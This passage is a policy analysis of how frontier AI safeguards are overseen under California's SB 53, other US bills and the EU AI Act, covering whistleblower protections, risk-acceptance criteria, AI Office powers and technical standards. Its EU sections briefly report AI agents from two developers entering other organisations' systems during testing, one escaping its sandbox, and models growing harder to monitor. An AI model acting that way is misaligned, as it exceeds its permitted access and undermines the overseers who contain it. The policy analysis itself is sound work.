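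There are good reasons to require publication. Before 2026 a company could ignore its own framework and risk little more than embarrassment. The Legislature found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient across developers, and a legal duty makes it harder for the least open company to stay silent. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report to compare with it. Legislators can also draw on what companies publish to write a stricter law.

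SB 53 provides for no inspector or auditor, and the public mostly gets a developer's account of its own tests in the developer's words. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was already objecting in November 2025 that nothing is verified. The attorney general can investigate under the office's general powers, but those are limited too. The state complains that its subpoenas drew little from OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. If that is right, the public is unlikely to learn more from the company's website.

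Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the floor set by SB 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it. This slightly understates the reporting duties but is accurate about safeguards. In US-Soviet arms control, inspectors checked what they found against limits the two governments had agreed, but SB 53 sets no such limit. An inspector sent to the invented developer would confirm that its safeguards stop 60% of attempts and that its head of product had signed the form, but would have no limit in the law to judge the 60% against.

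## Employees as a check on weak safeguards, from 2024

SB 53 does not provide for an inspector, so anyone who doubts a developer's account of its safeguards needs a source inside the company. Employees see the tests that went badly as well as the ones in the published summary. They also know when a safety team asked for more time and was refused, which public documents are unlikely to record.

### The exit agreements and the letter of 2024

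In early 2024, OpenAI expected departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI that February, later told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had done so. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, though the law had given Kokotajlo very little to bargain with.

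In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

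### Whom California protects, and for saying what

California's SB 53 met part of this request. Under the act, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or use a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, gives two readings. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. Under a narrow one, only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks would qualify. An employee might only learn which reading is right by suing after being fired.

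Contractors are not covered on either reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that late amendments removed them, leaving outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. Developers rely on such people to test safeguards, so this excludes some of the best witnesses. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower scope, telling the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly, and that the laboratories had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

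A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, and LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. LawAI also notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

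The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. Employees need only a sincere belief to use the channel, but protection against retaliation also requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished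 them.

An employee who sues has a fairly good chance of winning on the question of motive. They must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case. The state's own penalty for retaliation is weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

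### Weak safeguards that break no rule

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives employees a specific violation to report. LawAI adds that employees can now correct a company's misleading statements about its safeguards, but only by telling the authorities.

Neither of these helps much when the safeguards are weak and the company has been honest about them. The invented developer's safeguards stop 60% of misuse attempts, and its head of product approves every launch. A member of its safety team who thinks the latest approval was reckless has no violation to report, because the company has complied with the act, and must argue that the model is dangerous.

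On the earlier figures, the company should expect two events a year. If each would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, that is surely a substantial danger. But the company's lawyers could argue that 10 attempts a year is more realistic than 1,000, and that only 1 in 2,000 of the attempts that get through would succeed, not 1 in 200. The expected rate would then be 0.002 events a year, or one every 500 years. The act does not set how likely a catastrophe must be for the danger to count as "substantial", so the employee has to supply the acceptance criterion.

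An employee doesn't have to be right to be protected, because the statute requires reasonable cause, which is much less than proof. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a foreseeable harm that has not happened. This protection is broader than the Public Press reported. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", and its own comparison lists warnings before harm as unprotected. In a retaliation case, the judge might well hear detailed evidence about the safeguards to decide whether the employee's fear was reasonable. But a ruling for the employee would only protect their job, and the model would stay on sale.

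Some weak safeguards fall outside the danger ground. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so LawAI concludes that an attack directed by a person is not covered, however large. An employee who believes a model's filters will let criminals use it to shut down hospitals would therefore need to point to a broken promise or a false statement instead. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not qualify.

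The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the danger test for a different reason. In comments that the Assembly committee reproduces, they called its terms inherently subjective and said that researchers can disagree about what counts as a risk. They preferred existing law, which draws a clearer line by tying protection to illegal acts. They were right that the test is vague, but their alternative would not protect anyone who reports an inadequate safeguard that is legal, and most inadequate safeguards in the United States are legal.

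### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amended act dropped one that had covered contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. New York's general whistleblower law limits the effect of this omission, because it already protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this can mean significant harm to a single person, and that the law covers contractors as well as employees. An engineer who reports doubts about a filter is probably better protected under New York's general law than under California's new one, but many of the leading developers' staff work in California.

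Illinois copied California more closely. Its act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of a covered employee and the same two grounds, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and lets covered employees call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

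Federal law protects employees of private AI companies who report wrongdoing only through separate laws, each tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would fill much of the gap. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports to Congress, regulators and managers. Companies could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. A worker who proved retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

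The bill has no 50-person threshold, but it has an awkward clause about safeguards. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by supporters of the bill, point out that it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. An employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could cite almost any safeguard as its appropriate response. A retaliation case could easily become a dispute about whether the safeguards were adequate, with no standard to settle it and the employee's livelihood depending on the result. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase and to extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws, since as written it would not protect someone for reporting a violation of SB 53.

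The bill had seen no action since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October, the full House had approved its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The whistleblower protections were still only a proposal at that stage. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of the protections.

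### What employees have disclosed

Several of the best-known disclosures about safeguards came from OpenAI in 2024, before any of these AI laws existed. At the Senate hearing that September, Saunders described security weaknesses that outsiders could not have learned about from a published framework. He said that for long periods, these weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

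Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, said he had told the board in a memo that the company's protection against theft by foreign states was inadequate. OpenAI fired him that April. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The dispute was over whether the company had checked the model enough before approving it. It did not establish that GPT-4o's safeguards were inadequate, and the public had no test results to judge by.

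SB 53 would have given these employees uneven protection. Saunders testified to members of Congress, who may not count as a federal authority. The staff who spoke to the newspaper would have had no explicit protection. Aschenbrenner's case looks stronger because his memo went to people inside the company and concerned the security of its models, but he would still have needed to connect a possible theft to the kind of catastrophe the act describes.

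In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. The timing alone does not show whether the company punished her for speaking up, but if retaliation looks plausible, that may be enough to discourage other employees from raising concerns.

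There is no official count yet of reports made under SB 53. California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on the reports the office has reviewed, starting in January 2027. The figures will be anonymous and combined, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so even a large count would not show the public which company's safeguards had worried its staff, or whether the staff were right.

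### Are employees already the real check?

There is a reasonable argument that employees are an effective check on weak safeguards. Developers depend on a small number of specialists who can find work elsewhere, and the reversal over exit agreements shows that a few determined people can force a company to change its terms. Staff also do much of the checking as part of their jobs. Internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, without the need for a whistleblower. Employees already have access to the evidence, and they can act before a release, when a court usually can't.

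But this check works only if employees are willing to lose a great deal. Much of their pay is in shares that they often cannot sell until the company arranges a sale, so an employer can threaten far more than next month's salary. SB 53 does not mention the loss of equity, and Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the federal proposals would cover it. Employees on work visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid retaliation that affects a worker's immigration status.

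Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees often don't know the agreements are unenforceable. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule makes it illegal for a company to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, even if the company never uses it against anyone. One case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. The federal AI proposals would help people who had already spoken, but they include no such rule against the agreements themselves.

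Experience in finance also suggests that narrow definitions can stop a good law from working. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later widened the law. The term "covered employee" could cause similar trouble in California, and outside evaluators are in an even weaker position because they often contract with a testing organisation, not the developer.

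The most serious weakness is in how the government can respond to a report. Suppose a covered employee sends California's attorney general convincing evidence that a model's safeguards leave a high risk of a biological attack, even though they are lawful and accurately described. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The office can pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, and it might try an older law, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. It would also need specialists to assess the evidence, and LawAI recommends that the state recruit them. SB 53 has no equivalent of the independent expert body that the 2024 letter asked for.

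In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the EU AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. The directive also covers contractors and, unlike California's SB 53, family members. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

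The AI Act also differs in what an employee can usefully report. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate the serious risks those models pose, so an inadequate safeguard can itself be a breach, even if the company described it honestly. The employee can send the test results to an office that has technical staff and the power to disagree with the developer.

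## The EU regulator gains power to disagree, 2025 to 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers, which the Act calls providers, of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger specific to the most capable models that could do large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

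Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Like SB 53, it sets no limit on remaining risk, but the Commission may eventually have to say what "inadequate" mitigation means in order to enforce the article.

In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission filled in much of the detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way, at least until harmonised standards exist.

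### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the Code sets out how to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the provider carries out every step.

The provider starts with a list of the risks its model could create. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each of these, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which work much like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. They must refer to what the model can do, and the provider may add estimates of risk.

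The provider then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is, but it accepts a qualitative score and gives "moderate" as an example.

Companies must then add a safety margin, which their thresholds have often lacked. The margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the tests understated its abilities, or that people get around the safeguards.

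Suppose the invented developer estimates that its safeguards stop 98% of 1,000 attempts a year, which gives 0.1 expected events a year, and has set its limit at 0.2. Without a margin, it passes. If its tests overstated the safeguards and they stop only 95% of attempts, the figure is 0.25, so a margin wide enough to cover that error would make the developer fail. A margin that allowed only for a drop to 97% would give 0.15, and the developer would pass. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and leaves its size to the provider.

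A signatory may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Nothing in Commitment 4 lets a provider go ahead with an unacceptable risk because its rivals are doing so. As written, the rule is therefore stricter than the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. A provider could still try to include a comparison with rivals in its criteria for acceptable risk, if it could justify doing so.

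The Code never defines "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria as the criteria a provider uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable. "Appropriate" measures can be those that follow best practice, which the Code defines as what providers of such models accept as best. A regulator relying on that definition would start from the industry's own judgment of what is best. The Code partly corrects for this because it expects that signatories will often adopt at least the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

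### What the AI Office receives, and when

A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it. By the time each new model goes on sale, the provider must also supply a Model Report. This has to contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
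- all the test results relevant to understanding the risks
- the safeguards, with their limitations
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The Office can ask for more samples. An official can use them to check whether the company graded its own tests fairly, which would not be possible from a summary. California's attorney general receives nothing comparable without a subpoena. Providers must generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The public may see only summaries, which providers must publish if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

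All this comes too late to prevent a launch, because the Code does not make a provider wait for the Office's answer. If the Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends its reasons for going ahead. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office had the test results.

The provider must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A provider that found nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal because few established organisations do this work.

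The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or operationally. They should have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But they don't take part in the provider's decision. The Model Report must explain whether and how their findings affected that decision, and a provider could comply by explaining that it disagreed with them.

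### The powers in force since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, mostly through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first | Announced use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A reason connected with checking compliance | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Insufficient information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
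| 93 | Require mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For mitigations, an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | A finding that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None |

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, officials evaluating a model can demand its weights, its source code and access to the computers it runs on. They can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would let it trace their work. Without that rule, a company could see which questions the officials were asking and fix only the weaknesses they were testing for.

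The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, for example to health or safety. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. Under the slower ordinary procedure, a provider has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, and the Commission has up to five years after the conduct to impose a fine.

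When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

A recall would apply only within the EU. A provider might improve its safeguards everywhere to keep its European customers, but it might also leave Europe and keep selling the same model elsewhere. If it left, Europeans would still be exposed to a pandemic that someone used the model to start.

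### By what test could the Office find a criterion too lax?

If a provider follows the Code and honestly finds its model acceptable under its own criterion, the Code still gives the Office some grounds to object that the criterion is too weak. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and it requires the provider to justify its criterion. A provider would have trouble justifying "cut the risk by 90%", because that criterion doesn't account for how many people attempt misuse.

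Under Article 93, a more direct route, the Commission can require mitigations when its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. This wording does not refer to the provider's criterion, so a provider could not simply answer that it had met that criterion.

The hypothetical company whose safeguards stop 60% of attempts complies with California's law, but in Europe the Office would have clear grounds to challenge it. The Office could object that the company has no measurable tier and could test the safeguards itself. It would very probably treat two expected events a year as a serious concern.

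The developer with an estimate of 0.1 events a year and a limit of 0.2 would be much harder to overrule. Officials might believe that Europeans should not have to bear more than 0.01, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. The developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and might ask why the Office raised no objection when it received a framework with the 0.2 limit a year earlier.

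The Commission could answer that the harm would be extremely severe. It could also appeal to the precautionary principle, which the Code recognises for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, or point to stricter criteria in other companies' frameworks. The last argument is probably the most practical, because the Office sees every signatory's framework unredacted and can tell which company's criteria are unusually lax. But it helps little if the whole industry is lax in the same way.

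No court has yet considered any of these arguments.

### The first requests

Until August 2026 the Office could not compel a provider to let it test a model. Earlier that year, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described the offer as a reminder that EU regulators depended on volunteers. Anthropic was then under pressure to share its Mythos model with EU institutions. A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers started, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model only months later, Euronews reported in September (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

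The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Requests sent to so many companies at once are closer to a survey than an accusation, though the answers should let the Office compare the companies.

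The requests that followed in October concerned tests that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This directly affects whether safeguards are good enough, because many developers rely on monitoring to contain their models.

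It is not clear how promptly the companies reported the incidents. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. According to a wire story carried by Euronext, EU officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public. The Code requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the provider learning that its model was involved, so both companies could have informed officials before publishing and still have missed the deadline.

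On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any decision that a provider's safeguards, or the criteria behind them, were inadequate.

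### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

A formal case over the agents might fail before anyone discussed their safeguards. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

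Some of the text supports the Commission. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and signatories of the Code recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that this exception applied once the agents had reached real companies' systems, but the argument would be weak because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory.

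The exemption covers only activity before release, so whether a provider can use it may depend on which models were involved. It would be harder to use for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

If the lawyers are right, the Office can judge the filters on a finished product but not the sandbox in which a company tests a more capable version with fewer restrictions. That gap hardly matters for misuse by customers, who cannot reach an unreleased model, but it matters for dangers that come from the model itself, because the Office could not judge safeguards at the stage where this summer's failures occurred.

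### About forty safety specialists

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These counts probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

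Requests have gone out to more than 30 companies, so 40 specialists amount to little more than one per company. That may be enough to read Model Reports and spot weak arguments, but an evaluation under Article 92 could occupy much of the unit for weeks.

The Commission can bring in outside experts for evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the most experienced people in a small field. The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises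 creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

### Real power and borrowed definitions

There is a good case that Europe now has a real outside judge of safeguards. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can test a model and order changes without first finding that the provider broke a promise, and a provider that ignores the order risks a large fine. The threat may be effective even if the Commission never carries it out. A provider can offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make them binding, so some disagreements may lead to better safeguards without a ruling.

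Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell reply, in an open letter that Uuk describes, that the Office depends too heavily on the companies it supervises. They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also urge the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

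More staff and better access would largely answer that criticism, but the provider would still write the criteria. It chooses the tiers, the safety margin and how it estimates risk. The Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted this arrangement in August 2025, when they endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. An official who only checks whether a provider followed its own procedure does much the same job as California's attorney general, though with access to far better documents.

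The Commission can go further under Article 93, but it would have to defend an unwritten limit on risk, probably against an American company. McNeil notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology firms have already annoyed President Trump. Officials may therefore prefer to pursue clearer breaches. They could fine OpenAI or Anthropic for a late incident report, an incomplete answer or a missing risk assessment. Any such fine would be a serious penalty, but it would not require the Commission to decide how much risk a provider may leave in place.

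## Technical standards as an outside yardstick, 2023 to 2026

Since 1985, EU legislators have set general safety requirements for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A company that makes kettles for the European market can follow a published technical standard instead of persuading an official that each new kettle model is safe, and the authorities step in if they have reason to doubt the result. A standard for frontier AI could give the AI Office a risk limit written by someone other than the developer before any dispute began, which it currently lacks.

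### How a standard gains legal force

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission formally asks the European standards bodies to write standards. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts write a draft, the public comments on it, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

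The citation creates a presumption of conformity. The law treats a provider that follows the standard as meeting the obligations the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

If a cited standard capped the residual risk of biological misuse at 0.01 expected events a year, the AI Office would no longer have to argue from first principles that 0.1 was too high. A developer whose risk was 0.005 could expect the Office not to challenge it. One whose risk was 0.1 would be arguing against a written limit, though it could still try to show that it complied with the Act in another way, because harmonised standards are voluntary.

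The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. An annex to the standard matches each clause to the requirement it supports. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) warn in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that vague matching weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

Providers can use the Code of Practice to help show that they comply, but the Commission says that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, Hallensleben (2025) notes that the AI Office had the decision-making power over the Code, while national standards bodies have it over harmonised standards.

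### High-risk systems come first

Hallensleben chairs JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards. About 200 experts from some 25 countries work on it directly, and more than 1,000 others contribute through national bodies. The committee is writing standards for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The Act treats these systems separately from general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers have the duties in Article 55.

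Even the high-risk standards are late. The original deadline, set in May 2023, was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). A second request moved it to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

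CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had postponed the duties it supports. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

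Article 40 also tells the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models "as applicable". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, wrote that in November 2025 the Commission was holding off so that it could try out the Code first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have requested standards for models with systemic risk.

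That date is plausible. The first citation came 41 months after the first request, so at the same pace a request in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in June 2030. The procedure may change before then, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### Procedures and results

A process standard requires a company to follow certain procedures, such as keeping a register of risks or reviewing its safeguards before each release. A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve and specifies how to test whether it does. For car brakes, a process standard might require the maker to document its tests, while a performance standard would require the car to stop within a given distance from a given speed.

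Only a performance standard can settle whether safeguards are adequate. A hypothetical developer whose safeguards stop 60% of misuse attempts could still fully comply with a demanding process standard, with a complete risk register and signed minutes of every review.

Most existing AI standards concern process. EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists it as covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, among other things. The focus on process is partly because the article of law that EN 18286 supports requires a management system. For standards in general, the Commission's reviewers use a checklist that favours reproducible tests and requirements on the product itself over requirements on the company's competence or resources.

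ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, also covers management systems. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was unsuitable for the AI Act, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts. In management standards, risk often means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives. In safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it means the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could therefore manage risks to its objectives very well and still expose the public to too much risk of harm.

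Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The lapse in filtering on its contractor platforms began four months later. The certificate could still have been accurate, since it covered how the company managed AI and did not guarantee that a particular filter was running.

American guidance also leaves organisations to set their own limits on risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sets out how to govern, map, measure and manage risk, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 and 2025, NIST's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), drafted guidance on the misuse of highly capable models. The drafts advise developers to decide for themselves what level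 of misuse risk would be unacceptable. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts this kind of general guidance for developers of those models.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports are more specific about safeguards, but they describe what member companies do or recommend and don't require any company to achieve a particular result.

RAND's five security levels for model weights come closest to a performance standard, because each level names the attackers that the protection should withstand. However, nobody can realistically test whether protection meets the top level.

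### An invented standard for a misuse filter

The draft below is made up and is not based on any existing text. It shows what a committee would have to decide before a laboratory could pass or fail a filter against biological misuse.

| Subject | Draft clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The filter must block detailed help with making or spreading any agent on a published list | The developer could choose easy topics |
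| Attacker | A novice with $30,000, three months and access to publicly known jailbreaks | A pass against casual users would count |
| Coverage | Every route to the model, including contractors' platforms | The filter could work well but not be running |
| Test attempts | 500, from a secret collection that an outside laboratory keeps and renews | The developer could train the filter on the test |
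| Pass mark | No more than 4 of the 500 succeed | Two testers could read the same result differently |
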